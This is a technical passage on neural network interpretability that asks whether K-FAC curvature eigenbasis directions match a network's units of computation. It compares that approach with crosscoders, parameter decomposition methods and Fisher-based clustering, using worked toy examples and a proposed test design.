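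The limited number of directions may not be the only problem. LIB, PCA and K-FAC all choose their axes from averages of squares and products, which do not show whether a feature is used sparsely. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) relaxes both restrictions. A crosscoder is a learned dictionary that reconstructs the activations of several layers from one shared set of sparsely active features, which can outnumber the dimensions. The paper's crosscoders were trained on a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, with an added penalty for interactions between features inside the MLP.

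It then kept only the strongest feature at each neuron for each token. With the penalty, this preserved 63% of the loss recovered by the full reconstruction, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. The ordinary crosscoder also had sparse, overcomplete features, so these were not enough to produce sparse interactions. The gain came from training directly for sparse interactions, which is not possible with a formula based on two averaged matrices.

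## Whether the eigenbasis directions are units of computation

A unit of computation does one identifiable job, has a predictable effect when removed, and is active on some inputs but not others. Eigenbasis directions come closest to meeting the second requirement. Evidence on the other two is thin, and most of it concerns bands of thousands of directions, which can behave consistently even if no single direction is meaningful.

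### Evidence from whole bands

Units of computation should have independent effects. In the pruning experiments, the effects of the eigenbasis coordinates were close enough to independent that EigenDamage could delete most of a layer with little immediate rise in loss.

Tasks also differ in how strongly they activate each band of the spectrum. In the layers that Merullo and colleagues edited, memorized passages activated the bottom half of the eigenvectors about 1.6 times as strongly as questions from OpenBookQA, a science dataset that came with a relevant fact for each question. Ranking tasks by differences like this gave the same order as ranking them by how much the edit reduced performance.

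The result does not identify individual axes, just as the directions that a pruned layer keeps do not. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, the bottom half of the input eigenbasis contains 2,048 eigenvectors, and rotating them among themselves would not change their total response. The K-FAC edit constrains the axes slightly more because its mask selects pairs of eigenvectors, but mixing eigenvectors with nearly equal eigenvalues would hardly change what it deletes.

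### What single eigenvectors respond to

No published study seems to have labelled or visualized individual K-FAC or EK-FAC eigenvectors, the way researchers routinely do with neurons, though an informal attempt may exist. In some networks, one input eigenvector has a known meaning, but that meaning is not very informative.

In *Dissecting Hessian*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2020) found that the leading eigenvector of A in small image classifiers was almost exactly parallel to the mean activation, with a squared cosine that averaged 0.997. Most of these layers receive the output of a ReLU, which is never negative, so the mean is large compared with the variation around it. *MAC* (2025) describes an optimizer that approximates curvature from mean activations.

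The input direction v_1 is active to a similar degree on every input, so a coordinate u_i v_1^T acts much like a bias, adding a nearly constant amount along u_i. In one layer with 120 outputs, roughly the top 120 eigenvectors of the exact Hessian all shared this input direction. The top eigenvectors are therefore poor candidates for parts of the computation that only some inputs use. The pattern was weaker in networks with batch normalization, which removes the mean, and may also be weaker in language-model layers that read from the residual stream, where activations can be negative.

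Wu and colleagues also provide some support for K-FAC's axes. They reshaped the leading eigenvectors of the exact layer Hessian into matrices and found them close to rank one, as K-FAC assumes. The leading eigenspaces of networks trained from different starting points overlapped strongly, and the overlap peaked when the number of eigenvectors equalled the number of outputs. At that size, the space contains every output direction paired with the mean activation. The individual output eigenvectors could still differ greatly between networks, so the overlap does not show that the individual axes recurred.

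Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, comes closer to testing single curvature directions. Each entry of the empirical neural tangent kernel is the dot product of two inputs' output gradients with respect to the weights. If J stacks these gradients as rows, the kernel is J J^T. For squared error, the Gauss-Newton matrix is J^T J up to a constant, so the two have the same nonzero eigenvalues up to that constant. An eigenvector of the kernel assigns a number to each input, which one can compare with a label such as "the next word is a noun".

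Lin first used a small network trained on modular addition, whose solution is known to consist of waves. The leading 56 eigenvectors contained almost all of the waves for the individual numbers, and the next 56 contained almost all of those for their sum. For one family of 28 waves for the sum, the overlap was 26.5 out of 28, compared with 1.8 for random vectors. These results apply to the 56-dimensional spaces that the eigenvectors span, not to single eigenvectors. The first group matched its waves even before training, because of the structure of the inputs, so a match alone does not prove that training created a mechanism.

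The evidence on single directions comes from Gemma-3-270M, a small language model. Lin computed 25 eigenvectors for each of its 18 layers from 1,024 short passages of children's stories. Lin used half of the passages to choose the eigenvector that best identified each of 14 grammatical features, and the other half to test it. The best eigenvector beat the best principal component of the activations on 13 features. The eigenvector's AUROC was 0.994 for nouns, compared with 0.964 for PCA, and 0.799 for plurals, compared with 0.718.

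This suggests that gradients can reveal meaningful directions that PCA misses. However, the average advantage was only about 0.03, and the labels described the word the model was about to predict, which may favour a method that uses output gradients. Lin did not change the model along any of these directions, so the results are correlational. The method also uses exact gradients without K-FAC's factorization, so it can find directions that the eigenbasis cannot represent with one coordinate.

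### Three features in a plane

Suppose a layer has two inputs that carry three features, along unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

f_1 = (1, 0), f_2 = (−0.5, 0.87), f_3 = (−0.5, −0.87).

Exactly one of two features is active on each input, with a strength of 1. If the features are equally common, the covariance A is half the identity matrix. Both eigenvalues are then 0.5, so every direction is an eigenvector and A does not determine which pair of axes to use.

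If the frequencies are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then

A = [[0.625, −0.043], [−0.043, 0.375]],

with eigenvalues of about 0.63 and 0.37. The leading eigenvector, v_1, is about 10 degrees away from the commonest feature. The second, v_2, lies between f_2 and the opposite of f_3. The table gives each eigenvector's dot product with each feature.

| Eigenvector | f_1 | f_2 | f_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v_1 | 0.99 | −0.64 | −0.35 |
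| v_2 | 0.17 | 0.77 | −0.94 |

Each feature is active on only some inputs, but both eigenvectors respond to all three features. Among the inputs that activate v_2 most strongly, the second feature would appear where the activation has one sign and the third where it has the opposite sign.

The axes can also be very sensitive to the data. Changing the feature frequencies from (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) to (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) changes the leading eigenvector from f_1 to f_2, which turns the axis by 60 degrees even though the features have not moved.

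Ties like this also arise in trained toy models. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) trained 3,200 small networks of the kind that Elhage and colleagues used, and found that the features together filled almost all of the available dimensions. In that case, the paper's theory implies that each feature lies within a space where all the eigenvalues are equal. The paper's matrix is the sum of the outer products of the feature directions in the weights, so it does not depend on frequency, but it has the same ambiguity. Its eigenvectors can identify the plane that three features share without identifying the features.

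### Perpendicular matrices

The eigenbasis consists of matrices, and a layer can have many more orthogonal matrices than orthogonal inputs. Two rank-one matrices are orthogonal if either their output directions or their input directions are. Superposition among a layer's inputs therefore doesn't by itself prevent an orthogonal basis of weight matrices from matching the layer's mechanisms.

Give the layer three outputs, one to detect each feature, and follow it with a ReLU. The rows of W are f_1, f_2 and f_3, so

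W = e_1 f_1^T + e_2 f_2^T + e_3 f_3^T,

where e_k is the axis of output k. For the input f_1, the layer computes (1, −0.5, −0.5), and the ReLU returns (1, 0, 0). Each of the three terms does one job, and they are perpendicular to each other as matrices.

With squared error and labels sampled from the model's predictions, only the active output receives a gradient. The exact Fisher block is then

0.5 (e_1 ⊗ f_1)(e_1 ⊗ f_1)^T + 0.3 (e_2 ⊗ f_2)(e_2 ⊗ f_2)^T + 0.2 (e_3 ⊗ f_3)(e_3 ⊗ f_3)^T,

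up to a constant. Its eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues are exactly the three mechanisms. Curvature can therefore reveal them even though the layer has only two inputs.

K-FAC does not find them, because it makes all the outputs share one pair of perpendicular input axes. It gets the output axes right, since S has 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on its diagonal, but it splits each mechanism between two coordinates. For example,

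e_2 f_2^T ≈ −0.64 e_2 v_1^T + 0.77 e_2 v_2^T.

EK-FAC's correction does not help, because it keeps the same axes. Deleting a row of the grid would still remove exactly one mechanism here, because each output is part of only one mechanism.

A mechanism can be split much further in a larger layer. Suppose it reads along a unit vector spread evenly over ten input eigenvectors and writes along another spread evenly over ten output eigenvectors. Then 100 coordinates each hold 1% of its squared size. Any one of those coordinates would contain a small part of the mechanism, probably mixed with parts of others.

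The eigenvectors of the exact Fisher matrix can also fail to match the mechanisms. If the three features were equally common, the matrix's three nonzero eigenvalues would be equal, and any rotation of the mechanisms would also be a set of eigenvectors. If the output directions were 120 degrees apart, like the input directions, the mechanisms would not be perpendicular even as matrices, because each pair would have a dot product of (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25.

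### Independent on average

Two coordinates can be independent on average and still interact on every input. Suppose the gradient with respect to them is (1, 1) on half of the inputs and (1, −1) on the other half. The average Fisher matrix is the identity, so the quadratic approximation predicts that changing both coordinates by 1 raises the loss by ½ + ½ = 1. This averages an increase of 2 on the first half of the inputs, where the two changes reinforce each other, and 0 on the second half, where they cancel.

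The directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 would be better units, because each is active on half of the inputs and inactive on the rest. The Fisher matrix can't identify them, since the mean squared gradient is the same in every direction. The mean fourth power of the gradient can identify them, because it is 2 along either of these directions and 1 along either original coordinate.

*Unifying Low Dimensional Spectra in Deep Learning* (2024) finds a similar ambiguity in an idealized classifier whose hidden layers map the classes to maximally separated points. Each layer's Hessian has meaningful eigenvectors, which pair the average features of one class at the layer's output with those of one class at its input. But all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal, so with ten classes, any rotation of the 100 meaningful eigenvectors would be equally valid. In this case, a researcher must already know the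 classes to choose the meaningful axes.

### Learning components that few inputs use

Parameter decomposition divides a network's weights into components, and its training objective includes using only a few of them for any one input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition.

In that version, each component is a complete set of weights for the network. One penalty pushes the components to add up to the original weights. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes, then runs the network with only the top contributors. A second penalty applies to any difference from the original output. A third favours components that have low rank and span few layers.

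Braun and colleagues recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models with small errors. In one, the superposition network of Elhage and colleagues, each component corresponded to one feature. Another model computed more nonlinear functions than it had neurons. Their method is impractical for large models because each component takes up as much memory as the whole network.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses less compute by learning rank-one pieces u_c v_c^T of individual weight matrices. These have the same form as K-FAC's coordinates, but their input directions can outnumber the layer's inputs and need not be perpendicular. A second network learns to predict how important each piece is for each input. Pieces that tend to be active together can then be grouped into larger components.

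*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes a learned piece by the direction v_c it reads, the direction u_c it writes, and a function g_c that indicates when the network uses it. A K-FAC coordinate has both directions but no equivalent of g_c. One can measure v_j · a on any input, but a large value does not mean that the coordinate's contribution affects the output.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied the latest version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to a language model. Each piece has a predicted importance g_c between 0 and 1. During training, the method multiplies each piece by a number m_c between g_c and 1, so it can shrink or delete pieces with low importance but has to leave those with g_c = 1 alone. The output has to stay close to the original both when m_c is chosen at random and when an optimizer chooses it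 to cause as much damage as possible. Other penalties push the importances towards zero and discourage pieces that many inputs use.

Testing different combinations of deletions matters because two pieces can cancel each other. In the three-feature layer, the first output should be zero for the input f_2. The two eigenbasis coordinates that write to this output contribute −0.63 and 0.13, which sum to −0.5, so the ReLU returns zero. Deleting both coordinates leaves the output at zero, but deleting only the first raises it to 0.13. The first coordinate is therefore necessary by this stricter test, even though it is needed only to cancel the second.

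If every combination of the unused coordinates must be safe to delete, the layer needs four of its six eigenbasis coordinates on the input f_2 and three on each of the other inputs, which averages 3.3 at the frequencies above. If the layer is split into the pieces e_k f_k^T instead, it needs exactly one piece on every input. VPD's objective favours these pieces, but diagonalizing A and S does not.

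Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 pieces were in use across 24 weight matrices, and the model needed an average of 205 of these pieces at any one position in a text. They report that the pieces usually respond to coherent kinds of text, and they also report editing the model's predictions about emotions by hand.

The decomposition is far from exact. Keeping only the pieces with nonzero importance raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, about the loss the original model had reached after 12% of its training. An optimizer searching for harmful combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces changed the output by a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps and 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think complete robustness would be desirable, but these results show that "unimportant" pieces can matter a great deal in combination. Some pieces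 also appeared to have two unrelated functions, depending on the sign of the activation along v_c, much as v_2 responds to two features with opposite signs.

Diagonalizing an average is practical because it needs no training and gives the same answer every time, unless eigenvalues are tied. VPD, by contrast, has five loss terms whose weights someone must choose, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they are not confident that their choices are the best. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes Local Loss Landscape Decomposition, which is closer to K-FAC because it starts from gradients. The method learns directions that reconstruct each example's gradient from a few active terms, so it can use differences between examples that K-FAC averages away.

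### Grouping learned components with K-FAC

If K-FAC's geometry reflects how a network divides its computation, it should help identify which learned pieces belong to the same mechanism. Mayner tested this experimentally in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, an undated report on Goodfire's website. The report was online by September 2026 and has not been peer reviewed.

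Mayner took 20 existing decompositions of small networks with known mechanisms, 15 made with the stochastic method and five with VPD. He kept the pieces fixed and grouped them using ten measures of similarity. One of these, coactivation, counts two pieces as similar if the network tends to need them on the same inputs. His main hypothesis was that Fisher cosine, a measure based only on output gradients, would do better than coactivation. He included K-FAC similarity, which also uses the weights, as a comparison.

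The adjusted Rand index measures how well a grouping matches the true one. It is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random grouping. The table also gives the AUROC, here called AUC, for ranking pairs from the same mechanism above other pairs.

| Measure | Adjusted Rand index | AUC for pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Coactivation | 0.992 | 0.997 |
| K-FAC similarity | 0.248 | 0.942 |
| Fisher cosine | −0.012 | 0.422 |

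K-FAC distinguished correct pairs (two pieces of the same mechanism) from wrong ones well but produced poor groups. This can happen because most pairs are wrong. With 100 mechanisms of two pieces each, there are 100 correct pairs and 19,800 wrong ones. At an AUC of 0.942, a correct pair would rank below about 1,150 wrong pairs on average.

The average also obscures a large difference between decomposition methods. K-FAC scored 0.800 on the five VPD networks, so its average on the other 15 was about 0.06. For VPD, Mayner excluded ten output matrices that failed a quality check, so that result covers only input matrices. Five networks of one type are too few to tell whether VPD's pieces suit K-FAC better in general.

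The results reversed on 27 artificial decompositions with planted groups. K-FAC scored 0.314 and Fisher cosine 0.361, while coactivation was at chance. Coactivation could not tell pairs apart on this benchmark, so Mayner treats the result as a diagnostic rather than a win over a working method. The result still shows that K-FAC's similarity can contain information about mechanisms when coactivation does not.

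Mayner then grouped the pieces of the 67-million-parameter language model into 1,024 clusters. This model has no known correct grouping, so he measured how much its predictions changed when only some of the clusters were active. The predictions changed more with the K-FAC clusters than with the coactivation clusters, by 0.0109, compared with an average of about 0.008 in validation. The K-FAC clusters also did worse than clusters from a control measure that ignored gradient directions.

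In one example, the model had to predict the word "her" after a sentence about a businesswoman. The selected coactivation clusters alone restored 99.9% of the model's ability to predict it, while the selected K-FAC clusters restored 0.1%. Removing the K-FAC clusters disturbed the model less on unrelated text, but these clusters also had much less effect on the behaviour they were supposed to control.

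The experiment tests K-FAC as a measure of similarity between pieces that another method has already learned, not the eigenbasis itself. A natural way to compare two pieces with K-FAC is

(u^T S x)(v^T A y),

where one piece is u v^T and the other is x y^T. For any two different coordinates of the eigenbasis, this is zero by construction. It therefore gives no information about which of them work together, and good or bad clustering of learned pieces says little about whether the coordinates are units.

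### A direct test

A direct test would start with layers whose mechanisms are known and check whether single coordinates match them. Some of these layers should have perpendicular input and output directions and mechanisms with distinct frequencies. In those layers, K-FAC should find each mechanism if only one is active at a time, so failure would suggest a problem with the test. Researchers could then increase the overlap between directions, and separately make the frequencies more equal, to see which change makes the match fail.

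The controls need to separate the two halves of the eigenbasis:

- Principal components of the activations, paired with random output axes, would show how much the gradients contribute.
- The SVD would show how much one can learn from the weights alone.
- Random rotations on both sides would give the match expected by chance. They have as many coordinates as the eigenbasis, and so as many opportunities for a lucky match.
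- Rotations that mix only eigenvectors with similar eigenvalues would preserve each band while changing its individual axes.

If the eigenbasis did no better than the last control, the results would support the bands, but not the single directions, as units of computation. Including the eigenvectors of the exact Fisher matrix in small layers would also help distinguish the limits of the K-FAC approximation from the limits of curvature itself.

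Ablations should be the same size, because otherwise coordinates with large coefficients would look important for that reason alone. One can move the coefficient of each u_i v_j^T toward zero by the same amount, rather than deleting the coordinate, and measure the change in loss separately on inputs that use the mechanism and inputs that don't. In the three-feature layer, shrinking e_3 f_3^T affects only the third feature. Deleting the coordinate e_3 v_2^T, which holds most of that mechanism, lowers the third output from 1 to 0.12 when f_3 is active, but also raises it from 0 to 0.22 when f_2 is active.

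The test should also recompute the eigenbasis on data with different frequencies while keeping the weights fixed. The mechanisms would be the same, so coordinates that represent them should not change. To avoid relying on a chance match, researchers should select the best coordinate for each mechanism on one part of the data and measure its effect on another, as Lin did for grammatical features.

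For a language model, the pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues learned could serve as a provisional reference. One could count the eigenbasis coordinates needed to reproduce 90% of each piece's squared size, and compare that count with the count for random rotations. A small count would suggest that two very different methods had found similar parts. A large count would be harder to interpret because the learned pieces may be wrong, so the comparison would also need equal-size ablations of the pieces and the eigenbasis coordinates on new text.
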